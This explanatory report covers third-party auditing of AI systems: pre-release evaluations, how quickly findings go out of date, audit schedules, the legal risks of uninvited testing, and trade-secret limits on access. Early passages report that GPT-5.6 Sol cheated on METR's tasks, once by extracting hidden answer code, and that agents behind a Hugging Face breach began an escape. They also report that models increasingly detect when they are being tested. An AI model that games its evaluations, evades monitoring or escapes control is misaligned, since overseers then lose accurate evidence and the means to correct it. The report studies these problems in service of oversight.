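Apollo received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and a second one two days later. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model without one.

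Other findings have mostly agreed with the developer's. Anthropic described METR's results for Claude Mythos 5.1 as consistent with its own view that the model's effect on AI research was in line with current trends. This agreement provides only limited confirmation, because METR (2026) relied mainly on evidence from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and supplemented it with its own tests.

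Smaller changes, such as stronger safeguards, are more common than cancelled launches. According to the UK government, the AI Security Institute tests models after release as well as before, so it may find problems the early tests missed.

Some of this work also isn't an audit in the strict sense. For example, METR (2026) did not set out to check whether Claude Opus 5.5 complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text.

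Even a good test before release can miss what matters later. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

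The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts. It was about 11 hours if METR counted them as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

METR published its findings on 26 June, twelve days before the agents behind the Hugging Face breach began their escape. It had found the tendency to cheat but could not have known what it would lead to, and most of those agents ran on a different model from the one METR had tested.

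METR had also found it reassuring that the bad behaviour was so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. OpenAI's monitoring did raise an alert the day after METR's post, but the staff who responded let the run continue. A test of the model shows little about whether the company will act on the problems it notices. METR also warned that this sort of evaluation can't establish whether models are learning to evade the developer's monitoring, since finding that out requires deep access to internal systems.

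Auditors who test a model before release have no ordinary users to study. Ten days of testing can't show whether people will become emotionally dependent on a chatbot over six months. Customers will also connect the model to tools and data that no tester thought of. The tests can also be too easy. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find the upper limit of the model's abilities.

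The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that models increasingly recognise when they may be in a test. This makes their good behaviour before release weaker evidence of how they will behave afterwards.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors must find a way to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the research lab Transluce, objected that sampling random conversations doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. Each is right about the weakness of the other's method. Real conversations show how a model behaves with users, but an auditor who relies on them finds dangerous behavior only after it has occurred.

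### How findings go out of date

Suppose an auditor examines a model on 1 January, finishes the report on 1 April and has it published by 1 May. The developer releases a new version every two months.

| Date | Stage of the audit | Version in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | The auditor examines version 1 | 1 |
| 1 March | The auditor is still working on the report | 2 |
| 1 April | The report is ready | 2 |
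| 1 May | The public can read the report | 3 |

Suppose a developer releases a new version every two months and an auditor examines version 1 in January. Version 2 replaces it a month before the report is written, and version 3 is out by the time the report is published. If the auditor repeats the work every January, the next report covers version 7 and appears a year after the first. Until then, customers using versions 3 to 8 have only the report on version 1 to guide them. The auditor would have to examine a version, write the report and publish it in under two months for the report to describe the version people are using.

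An old finding may still apply if the new version is very similar, but a customer usually can't tell whether it is. Brundage and colleagues note that providers sometimes switch to a weaker or compressed model when their servers are overloaded, without telling anyone.

The two-month interval is only slightly shorter than those in some real schedules. METR published its summaries for Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on 9 June, 1 September and 9 November 2026, at intervals of 12 and about 10 weeks. The observations in the last summary were 47 days old at publication, because METR had made them on 23 September, using an early snapshot of the model (METR, 2026).

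By then METR had also finished a broader study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and it referred readers to that instead. That study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is more recent, draws on much more internal information, and covers the company as well as its models. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take more of the study on trust.

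An auditor can also try to estimate how long a finding will remain valid. In November 2025 METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. It then used deliberately high estimates to project the past rate of improvement forward, which gave an upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR judged that models with time horizons below about 20 hours were unlikely to speed up AI research tenfold or to survive independently of human control. It therefore considered these risks low for the next six months, unless progress suddenly accelerated.

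A forecast like this is more useful than a verdict on one version, because readers know when to stop relying on it and what would make it wrong sooner. But METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified. The forecast is also hard to check. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a revised set of tasks two months after the projected date, the model scored below the upper bound under METR's usual method and far above it under the other two.

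Findings about a company's procedures usually stay valid longer. Suppose the auditor in the example also finds that a safety team must approve the test results before any version is released, and that the team has the power to refuse. That finding still holds for version 3 if the company keeps the rule, and the auditor can check several past releases to see whether staff followed it. Brundage and colleagues suggest assessing slow-moving matters such as governance, safety culture and incident response in depth once or twice a year.

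Procedures can change quickly under commercial pressure. If the Financial Times was right about OpenAI's testing, a report on the company's earlier practice would soon have become misleading. A bad model can also pass a good procedure, so auditors still have to test some models.

### Yearly, after an event or all the time

An auditor can return at fixed intervals, after particular events or not leave at all. The table compares the three schedules.

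| Schedule | Cost | Delay in finding a fault | Risk of dependence on the auditee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed intervals | Predictable | Often months | Moderate: the auditor wants the next contract |
| After events | Depends on how many events count | Short, if the auditor hears of the event | Moderate: the company may control what the auditor hears |
| Continuous | Highest, because of permanent systems and staff | Potentially minutes or days, if software can detect the fault | High: the auditor needs constant access and perhaps a long contract |

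If a system is audited yearly and the results are published four months after each examination, a fault that appears just after an examination could stay out of public view for 16 months. If faults appear at random, the average delay is ten months. Auditing every six months reduces the average to seven months but roughly doubles the cost. METR's company-wide risk assessments in 2026 were about half a year apart, in February to March and August to October, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*.

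Events that could trigger an audit include a new release, a large training run or a serious incident. A developer that releases a version every two months would need at least six audits a year, so most would have to be small. Brundage and colleagues point out that experts haven't agreed on how large a change should require a new audit. The developer usually learns of an incident first, and if it alone decides which incidents are serious, it can avoid an audit by classifying them all as minor.

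Continuous auditing works best for things that change quickly and that software can measure, such as a model's settings or its answers to a fixed set of questions. Brundage and colleagues would combine it with "live certification", in which a certificate would state the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the model. If any of these changed significantly, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed the change. Similarly, an aviation organisation must apply to amend its certificate if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

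Outsiders can do some monitoring. A tool called stampr-AI checks whether the model behind a public interface has changed by looking for differences in its "fingerprint". A detected change could warn readers that an old audit may no longer apply, but someone would still have to find out whether the new version is more dangerous.

Software can't judge a company's safety culture. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing auditors inside the company to judge it is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

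Auditors can also depend too heavily on a client for income. Accounting rules elsewhere often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's yearly fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could easily stay below those limits, because there are so few frontier developers. METR was not paid for its evaluations of Anthropic's models, but even an unpaid auditor needs the company's permission to return.

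Brundage and colleagues recommend using all three schedules, with a lead auditor to combine the evidence. That makes sense for limiting cost and delay, but it would be safer if one organisation didn't do everything. Auditors working in the company's offices could collect the evidence, while a separate team that works elsewhere and has no contract to renew could interpret it.

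## May an outsider test an AI system without the owner's permission?

In the United States, an outsider can usually test a public AI system without committing a federal crime, but the company can close the outsider's account or sue for breach of contract. In the European Union, some researchers have a legal right to data from the largest online platforms, but nobody has a similar right to test an AI model.

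### One uninvited audit, step by step

Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, planned to find out whether hiring websites rank candidates differently by race, gender or age. They would create profiles for invented job seekers, advertise invented jobs, and see how the sites ranked the candidates. The sites they named included LinkedIn, Monster and Glassdoor. They would pay any fees and state in each profile and advertisement that it was not real, so that no genuine applicant wasted time on it. They also knew that they would be breaking the sites' terms of service, which ban false information or fake accounts. (Both later worked on the Pymetrics audit, which the company had invited.)

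Each step of such an audit carries its own legal risk in the United States.

| Step | What the auditor does | Main legal risks |
|---|---|---|
| Creating test accounts | Registers invented job seekers and employers | Breach of contract; a computer-misuse claim if the auditor gets past a genuine identity check |
| Automated querying | Runs software that repeats the same searches | Breach of a ban on automation; an anti-circumvention claim if the software defeats a technical block |
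| Collecting outputs | Saves the ranked lists | Breach of a ban on scraping; privacy claims if the lists include real people |
| Publishing | Names the company and reports the result | A defamation suit, or a claim for lost business |

Chatbots' terms of service often prohibit testing them. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the research that exposes weaknesses, such as bypassing a model's safeguards. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work.

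### Computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. It covers practically every computer connected to the internet. Penalties range from a fine to ten years in prison, and anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can sue. The Act doesn't define "authorization", and for years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms made access unauthorised.

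Wilson and Mislove went to court in 2016, before starting the audit, to find out whether they could legally test a system without its owner's permission. Their fellow plaintiffs included Christian Sandvig, whose 2014 paper had proposed auditing internet platforms in this way. The plaintiffs argued that prosecuting them for the research would violate their right to free speech. The government replied that they faced no real threat of prosecution, but the head of the Justice Department's computer-crime section testified that such a prosecution was not "impossible".

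In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the US District Court for the District of Columbia decided that the research would not be a crime, so it did not rule on free speech. It reasoned that terms of service are long, change often and give people poor warning of what they might be imprisoned for. If breaking them were a crime, each website would become "its own criminal jurisdiction". The court concluded that a user commits the offence only by bypassing an "authentication gate", such as a password check that establishes who may see the information. Wilson and Mislove would not be doing so, because they would be using passwords issued for their own test accounts.

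The court didn't decide whether it would be illegal for Wilson to use borrowed business details to get through a check on CareerBuilder, as he had once done. It also didn't decide whether a letter telling an auditor to stop would withdraw permission to visit a public site. It warned that breaking a site's terms might still lead to civil liability under other laws. The law firm ZwillGen (2020) noted that the decision doesn't bind courts outside the District of Columbia.

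A year later the Supreme Court heard the case of Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia who had searched a police database for a licence plate in return for about $5,000. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury had convicted him under the CFAA, and a judge had sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. In *Van Buren v. United States*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett (2021) wrote that liability under the Act depends on whether the gates are "up or down", meaning whether a person can or cannot enter a computer system or a particular area within it. Van Buren could enter the database, so his bad motive didn't matter. Barrett added that the government's reading could make it a crime to use a pseudonym on Facebook. The opinion also cited a brief on online civil-rights testing from a group that included Karrie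 Karahalios, another of the *Sandvig* plaintiffs.

A footnote in *Van Buren* does not settle whether only technology can close a gate or whether a contract or policy can too. Orin Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, found this puzzling, since the Court had just refused to let a workplace policy decide the case. Despite the footnote, Kerr, a law professor who had urged the Court to read the Act narrowly, concluded that violating terms of service is not a crime under the Act. He expected lower courts to work out which barriers count as closed gates.

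The federal appeals court for the western states applied the test to scraping. hiQ Labs collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which staff might leave. LinkedIn told it to stop and tried to block it. Judge Marsha Berzon's opinion for the court in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) held that collecting data anyone can see is probably not access "without authorization". The National Law Review quotes the court's reasoning that a public website "has erected no gates to lift or lower in the first place". But the ruling was preliminary. Proskauer's *Taking Cue from the Supreme Court's Van Buren Decision* explains that the court found only that hiQ had raised serious questions about whether LinkedIn could use the CFAA against it.

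*hiQ* helps an auditor of public web pages much more than an auditor of a chatbot because, as Longpre and colleagues note, the leading AI models generally require an account and their outputs are not public. The chatbot auditor therefore has to rely on *Sandvig* and *Van Buren*. An auditor who opens an ordinary account has a good argument that the access was authorized. The argument is much weaker for someone who returns under another name after the company has closed the first account. The *Sandvig* opinion quotes an earlier appeals court ruling that a person can violate the CFAA once the owner has explicitly revoked permission. AI companies do suspend researchers, so whether returning after a suspension violates the CFAA may be the most important question that the three cases leave open.

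In 2022 the Justice Department reduced the risk further by telling federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy protects people who access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, who take care to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to improve security. The department also said in its announcement that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, which is almost exactly what Wilson and Mislove planned to do, would not by itself justify charges.

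The policy defines research in terms of security flaws, and it is unclear whether a chatbot's racial bias or bad medical advice counts as one. A later administration can withdraw the policy, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing.

### The ban on breaking digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress passed it in 1998, largely to deter copying of films and music, but software is copyrighted too. An auditor who defeats a technical block to reach the software behind an AI product could therefore face a claim even without copying anything. It is less clear whether the section covers a prompt that merely gets a model to answer a question it would normally refuse.

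A company can sue over a violation. A violation is a crime only if the person acted wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, so a consultancy that sells its findings is at greater risk of prosecution than a university.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, can exempt certain uses. Security researchers already have an exemption, which the Copyright Office expanded in 2021. But it covers only work on a device the researcher lawfully acquired, or on a computer whose owner has given permission. Most leading AI models run on the developer's own servers, so an uninvited auditor meets neither condition.

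In 2023 a petition asked for a new exemption from section 1201 to let researchers investigate bias in generative AI. The Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, and the Librarian followed the advice. The Office accepted that the research was important. But it found that the obstacles researchers described, such as account suspensions and query limits, came from the companies' control over their own services rather than from section 1201. An exemption would have left those obstacles in place. The Office suggested that Congress or other agencies were better placed to act.

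That reasoning is hard to fault, but an exemption would have removed one possible claim against researchers. Without it, they have to guess whether a company would bring that claim. The exemptions granted in 2024 last three years, and the next set is due in October 2027.

### Lawsuits over contracts and criticism

Breaking a company's terms of service may not be a crime, but it can still be a breach of contract. After hiQ won in the appeals court, for example, the case went back to the trial judge, who found in November 2022 that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and paying people to open fake accounts. hiQ then agreed to a $500,000 judgment against it.

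To recover substantial damages for a breach, a company normally has to show that the breach caused a loss. Test accounts and a few thousand queries rarely cost a large platform much. The larger loss comes from bad publicity when the auditor publishes. X Corp., which owns the social network formerly called Twitter, tried to make the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit group, pay for that kind of loss.

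CCDH had collected posts from X automatically and published reports saying the platform allowed hate speech and misinformation to spread. X sued in 2023, alleging that the scraping broke its terms of service. It also made a CFAA claim because CCDH had used another organisation's login to reach data about X held by a third company. X wanted compensation for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising.

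In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the suit, writing that the "case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*). X could not recover its losses as damages for breach of contract because they came from advertisers' reactions to the reports, not from the scraping. The CFAA claim failed because X had not shown the kind of technical loss the Act covers. *Van Buren* helped CCDH on this point because the Supreme Court had said that the Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms such as corrupted files.

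X appealed. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the appeals judges seemed sceptical at the 2026 hearing. One questioned the claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the non-profits could be liable for publishing true information. The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

If the judges uphold the dismissal, companies in those states will find it harder to use a scraping ban to claim damages for criticism. They could still ask a court to order an auditor to stop, or claim the cost of dealing with the scraping itself. They can also sue over the publication. X sued Media Matters, a media watchdog, for defamation after it reported that X showed big brands' advertisements next to extremist posts. X accused Media Matters of setting up accounts to force those combinations to appear. Many companies could make the same complaint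 about an audit that uses test accounts.

X pursued these claims for 15 months in several courts before Media Matters tried to bring them together in San Francisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Media Matters' Delay in Suing X Troubles Ninth Circuit Judges* (2025). In December 2025 the appeals court lifted an order blocking X's case in Ireland, because Media Matters had waited too long to request the order (Varona, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*, 2025). Ireland has no equivalent of the First Amendment, so an American auditor who publishes online can't assume that American free-speech law will decide a lawsuit over the publication.

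Even a weak lawsuit can deter researchers who can't afford a lawyer. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X for fear that Elon Musk, its owner, would sue them. A company can also punish a researcher without suing. After an artist found that Midjourney's image generator produced near-copies of existing pictures, Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or justification. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars.

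### Researchers' rights in the European Union

The EU has gone further than the United States by giving some researchers a right to data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act creates two routes for getting data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The first route is for data that the platform doesn't publish, such as records of what its recommendation algorithm showed people. A researcher applies to a national regulator and must show a link to a research organisation and independence from commercial interests, disclose the funding source, and provide a plan for keeping the data safe. The project must concern risks that the platform poses to society in the EU, or the platform's efforts to reduce them. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, because it doesn't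 have the data or because disclosure would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. The researcher must publish the results free of charge. Detailed rules for this route have applied since 29 October 2025.

The second route covers data that is already public on the platform. It doesn't require a regulator's approval, and it is open to researchers at non-profit organisations as well as academics.

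On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing the second route. It found that X's terms banned eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping, and that X put unnecessary barriers in the way of those who asked for access. X had tried to enforce the same kind of ban against CCDH in California. The fine also covered breaches concerning X's blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements.

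Article 40 grants a right to data only. It doesn't authorise anyone to run experiments or open fake accounts, and it doesn't cover a hiring program or an AI model that isn't part of one of these very large services. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, also worried that Article 40 left out investigative journalists and many civil society groups. The Act's yearly audits are a separate requirement.

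The EU's AI Act gives outside researchers even less. They can't demand access to a model or its training data for their own studies. Developers of high-risk systems have to prepare technical documents, but these are for the authorities, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models on its behalf. Hartmann and colleagues call this a regulatory gap and want the Act amended to allow third-party audits with access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems. Until then, a researcher studying how a hiring program treats immigrants has to rely on the company's goodwill or on what they can learn from outside.

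EU law offers some protection against prosecution. The preamble to the 2013 directive on attacks against information systems states that breaking a website's terms should not, on its own, lead to criminal liability. But national laws differ, and the statement doesn't prevent a civil claim.

### Promises not to sue

Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies solve much of the problem themselves by offering two kinds of safe harbour, which protect people who meet stated conditions.

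Under the legal safe harbour, the company would promise not to sue anyone doing good-faith research. It would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, give up any claim under section 1201, and waive the parts of its terms that forbid the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also avoid disrupting the service, and if they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

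For Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition is that the company not be the only judge of good faith. They point to Meta and Anthropic, which had safe harbours for security research in 2024 but kept "final and sole discretion" over who qualified. A researcher whose findings embarrassed the company could therefore lose protection.

A legal promise doesn't stop the company's software from suspending an account that sends suspicious prompts. The technical safe harbour is meant to deal with this. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and give them identifiable access keys, and would be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan has already acted as an intermediary for researchers using Meta's social media data. Alternatively, the company could run a transparent appeals process and restore accounts it had suspended unfairly. Advance approval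 is better for researchers, who may otherwise lose weeks of work waiting for an appeal, but a company could undermine it by accepting only a few friendly institutions.

Neither safe harbour can protect a researcher from prosecution. In some countries it is illegal to prompt an image generator for certain material, such as sexual images of children, even to check that it refuses. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue guidelines and, where appropriate, create safe harbours of their own.

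Many of the same researchers developed the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They noted that a flaw in one company's model often affects others, so a researcher who finds one may have to warn several companies with different rules. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security and include a safe harbour, and a shared centre to pass each report to everyone affected.

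Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the 2024 paper, though Longpre and colleagues still found its scope ambiguous. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta, are among the companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which contains a broader promise. Signatories agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing their riskiest models or publishing the findings, if the evaluators follow conditions much like those above. But this promise applies to evaluators given access under the code, and the company sets the criteria for choosing them, so it does little for someone who tests a model uninvited.

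In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any organisation can adopt. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* explains that the safe harbour defines good-faith AI research and clearly authorises it, because AI tests often don't fit the rules written for ordinary software. With a shared text, researchers would not have to interpret each company's policy, but they are protected only at companies that adopt it.

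Legislation would be more dependable. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a US Senate bill introduced in different versions in 2021 and 2023, would have protected researchers who collected public data from social media platforms and followed privacy rules. Neither version passed, and neither would have covered AI models in general. Deborah Raji's proposal, described in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), would have an oversight board certify outside auditors and a regulator arrange their access to data. This would give certified auditors a right of access, rather than only a defence if the company sued.

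### Why companies restrict tests

AI companies have three serious reasons to limit what outsiders do with their models.

The most obvious objection is the risk of misuse. A person who asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent may be a researcher or a terrorist, and their prompts can look identical. Longpre and colleagues reply that a legal safe harbour would not help the terrorist, because a court could review the person's conduct afterwards and refuse protection to anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules. They also argue that current terms of service mostly deter honest researchers, since attackers ignore them.

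This reply works well for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions. A company can wait until it has all the facts before deciding whether to sue, but it has to decide whether to block a dangerous answer before anyone reads it. Requiring advance approval would be reasonable for tests that could produce instructions for a weapon, but much less so for tests that compare how a chatbot answers people with different names.

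Companies also cite privacy when they block outsiders. LinkedIn said it was protecting its members when it tried to block hiQ. According to Haynes Boone's *Ninth Circuit Rejects LinkedIn Efforts to Block Web Scraping*, the courts were not persuaded, because members had chosen to make their profiles public and LinkedIn let other companies use members' data without their knowledge. In 2021, Facebook cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements with data from volunteers. The Commission responded publicly that the settlement did not prevent good-faith research.

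Privacy is a stronger argument when a test is designed to extract personal details from a model's training data. Researchers have shown that language models can reproduce such details, and the test may expose someone who never agreed to take part. The duty to stop, report and delete limits the damage but can't undo the first exposure.

The third concern is copying. A competitor can send a model a huge number of questions and train a cheaper model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. Automated audits can trigger the same alerts because they also send many questions, sometimes from several accounts. But many audits need far fewer answers than a competitor would. The simulated fairness audits by Goyal and colleagues, for example, used at most 100 queries per model. A company could set a generous limit for researchers, forbid them to train competing models on the results, and trace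 any abuse through the access keys that Longpre and colleagues propose.

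## How far can trade secrets and confidentiality limit an audit?

A company often has good reasons to keep some details of its AI system out of a published report, but much weaker reasons to withhold them from an auditor who has promised to keep them secret. Few courts have dealt directly with an auditor's access, because the leading cases came from people who wanted to know how a program had scored them, including a convicted man, a group of teachers and a phone customer.

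### What counts as a trade secret

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it meets three conditions. It must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union quoted these conditions from a 2016 directive in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The US Defend Trade Secrets Act, also from 2016, sets much the same conditions.

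Companies don't register trade secrets as they do patents. A company asserts that something is secret, and a court examines the claim only if there is a dispute. The table shows how the conditions apply to a hiring program.

| Part of the system | Can it be a trade secret? | What would weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, if the company keeps them private | Offering them for download |
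| Source code | Yes | Sharing it without confidentiality terms |
| Training data | The selection and mixture can be, even if each document is public | Using a standard public dataset unchanged |
| Thresholds, such as a pass mark | Sometimes | Telling applicants what the mark is |
| Test results | Sometimes, if they would help a competitor build a better product | Hiding them only to avoid embarrassment |

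Test results matter most for audits. If a test shows that a hiring program rejects too many women, the vendor has only a weak argument that the result is valuable because it is secret. The vendor could lose customers to its rivals if the result got out, but the rivals would learn almost nothing from it about how to build a hiring program.

Trade secret law restricts how people obtain and use information but lets them work things out for themselves. The EU directive allows anyone to study and test a product on public sale, and US law doesn't treat reverse engineering as theft. An uninvited auditor who works out a pass mark from a program's outputs therefore has a good defence to a trade secret claim, although the company might still sue for breach of its terms of service. US law also protects a person who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report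 a suspected violation of the law. This protection doesn't cover publishing the secret in a report.

Companies often cite copyright and privacy alongside trade secrets, but each restricts something different. Copyright protects the code as written, so it can stop an auditor from copying or publishing the code but not from describing what the program does. Privacy law protects the people whose details are in the data, and the company can't waive their rights, so even if a vendor let the auditor publish everything, the auditor would have to leave out the applicants' names. Removing the names would resolve the privacy objection but not any trade secret claim.

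### Loomis and the Houston teachers

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk for reoffending on all three of its scales. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, treated the weighting of the factors behind the scores as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced based on accurate information, and that he couldn't check the score without knowing how the program had calculated it.

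The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected this argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. He could check its list of 21 questions and answers, such as the number of times police had arrested him (12), and could argue that other evidence showed the score was wrong. But the court limited how judges may use COMPAS. The score must not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. Each report must also carry a warning to the judge that the developer has invoked secrecy, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have raised questions about racial disparities.

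Checking the answers would reveal a wrong number of arrests, but not a mistake in how the program weighs arrests. Judges who read the warning learn that they should be careful, but not how far the score might be off. Northpointe's secrecy was only part of the problem, because Wisconsin could have compared past scores with later offences without seeing the formula, as New York had already done. ProPublica used the same method in Florida.

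The Houston teachers did better a year later. Their school district rated them with SAS's EVAAS software, which compared the progress of each teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average. The software divided the result by its margin of statistical error, and a teacher who scored below −2 was rated "well below" standard. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

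SAS wouldn't show its algorithms even to the district, and the district neither checked the scores nor hired anyone to check them. An expert for the teachers had far more access to the code than any teacher would get, and still couldn't reproduce the scores. Each score also depended on the results of other teachers' pupils, so a teacher would have needed everyone's data to check her own. If she found an error, the district wouldn't promptly correct it, because doing so would require paying for a new analysis that might change all the other scores.

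In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. The judge compared them to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over a drug test and couldn't have their samples retested because the laboratory had destroyed them. An appeals court had overturned those dismissals. The Houston judge thought that a public body should drop a policy if relying on secret algorithms prevents it from giving its staff a fair hearing, but that SAS shouldn't have to reveal its secrets.

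The ruling let this claim go to trial, but the teachers lost their other claims, including the argument that the scores were irrational. The two sides then settled. According to a press release from the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement in practice ended the use of such scores to dismiss Houston teachers, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

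The cases came out differently mainly because of how much depended on the score. Loomis's sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, whereas Houston defined an ineffective teacher by her score. Neither court made a company reveal anything. But the Houston ruling gives vendors that sell to public bodies a commercial reason to allow audits, since those bodies may be unable to use a product that nobody can check. This doesn't extend to sales to private employers, because the constitutional right to due process applies only against the government.

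Some courts have gone further when software helps to prove guilt. In *United States v. Ellis*, a federal court ordered the company Cybergenetics to disclose its DNA-analysis code to the defence. In another case, a federal judge made New York City's medical examiner show its DNA program to a defence expert. The expert found that the program dropped some data from its calculations without making this clear to users, which a list of inputs like the one Loomis received would not have revealed.

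### Who decides whether a secret stays secret?

An Austrian phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the court calls CK, because software from Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and claimed a trade secret prevented it from saying more. According to the Viennese court that heard her case, the information she did receive suggested her credit was good.

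The Viennese court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed the data used, the formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of data that would have produced the same value. The expert said the company should also provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule over a year, so that she could verify this information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied. The explanation must be in plain language, so a complex formula would not be enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

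A company that thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access if that would compromise a business secret, and the Court held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket rule.

This is a better model for audits than either of the American rulings, because the company no longer decides whether its own claim is valid. The Court also recognised that the person affected and the person checking the system need different information. CK needs a short explanation she can understand, while the checker may need the formula. Staff at data protection authorities have a duty of professional secrecy and can demand any information they need for their work, but the ruling doesn't give private auditors the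 right to do the same. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts questions about when and how companies should consult an authority, and an extra burden on the authorities. An authority with no staff who understand credit models might end up relying on the company's own description of its trade secret.

Spain's Supreme Court went further in September 2025, in a case about BOSCO, government software that decides who qualifies for help with electricity bills. The transparency group Civio had asked to check the source code after hearing from people who said BOSCO had wrongly rejected them. According to FSFE (2026), a campaign group for free software, Spain's information authority refused, citing intellectual property and personal data.

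The Supreme Court ordered the government to release the code. Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025) reports that neither national security nor intellectual property automatically justifies secrecy when a public algorithm affects people's rights. Civio won the case, so it has an interest in reading the judgment broadly. A private vendor could argue that the ruling doesn't cover its products. The case also took seven years, and after a delay that long an auditor might receive code that is no longer used. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that Civio is preparing requests for other public algorithms, including some in social security and employment services.

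In the United States, the main recent dispute is about training data. Since January 2026, a California law has required developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the datasets they used. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law. Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* explains the company's argument that its choice of datasets gives it a competitive advantage and that even a summary would help its rivals.

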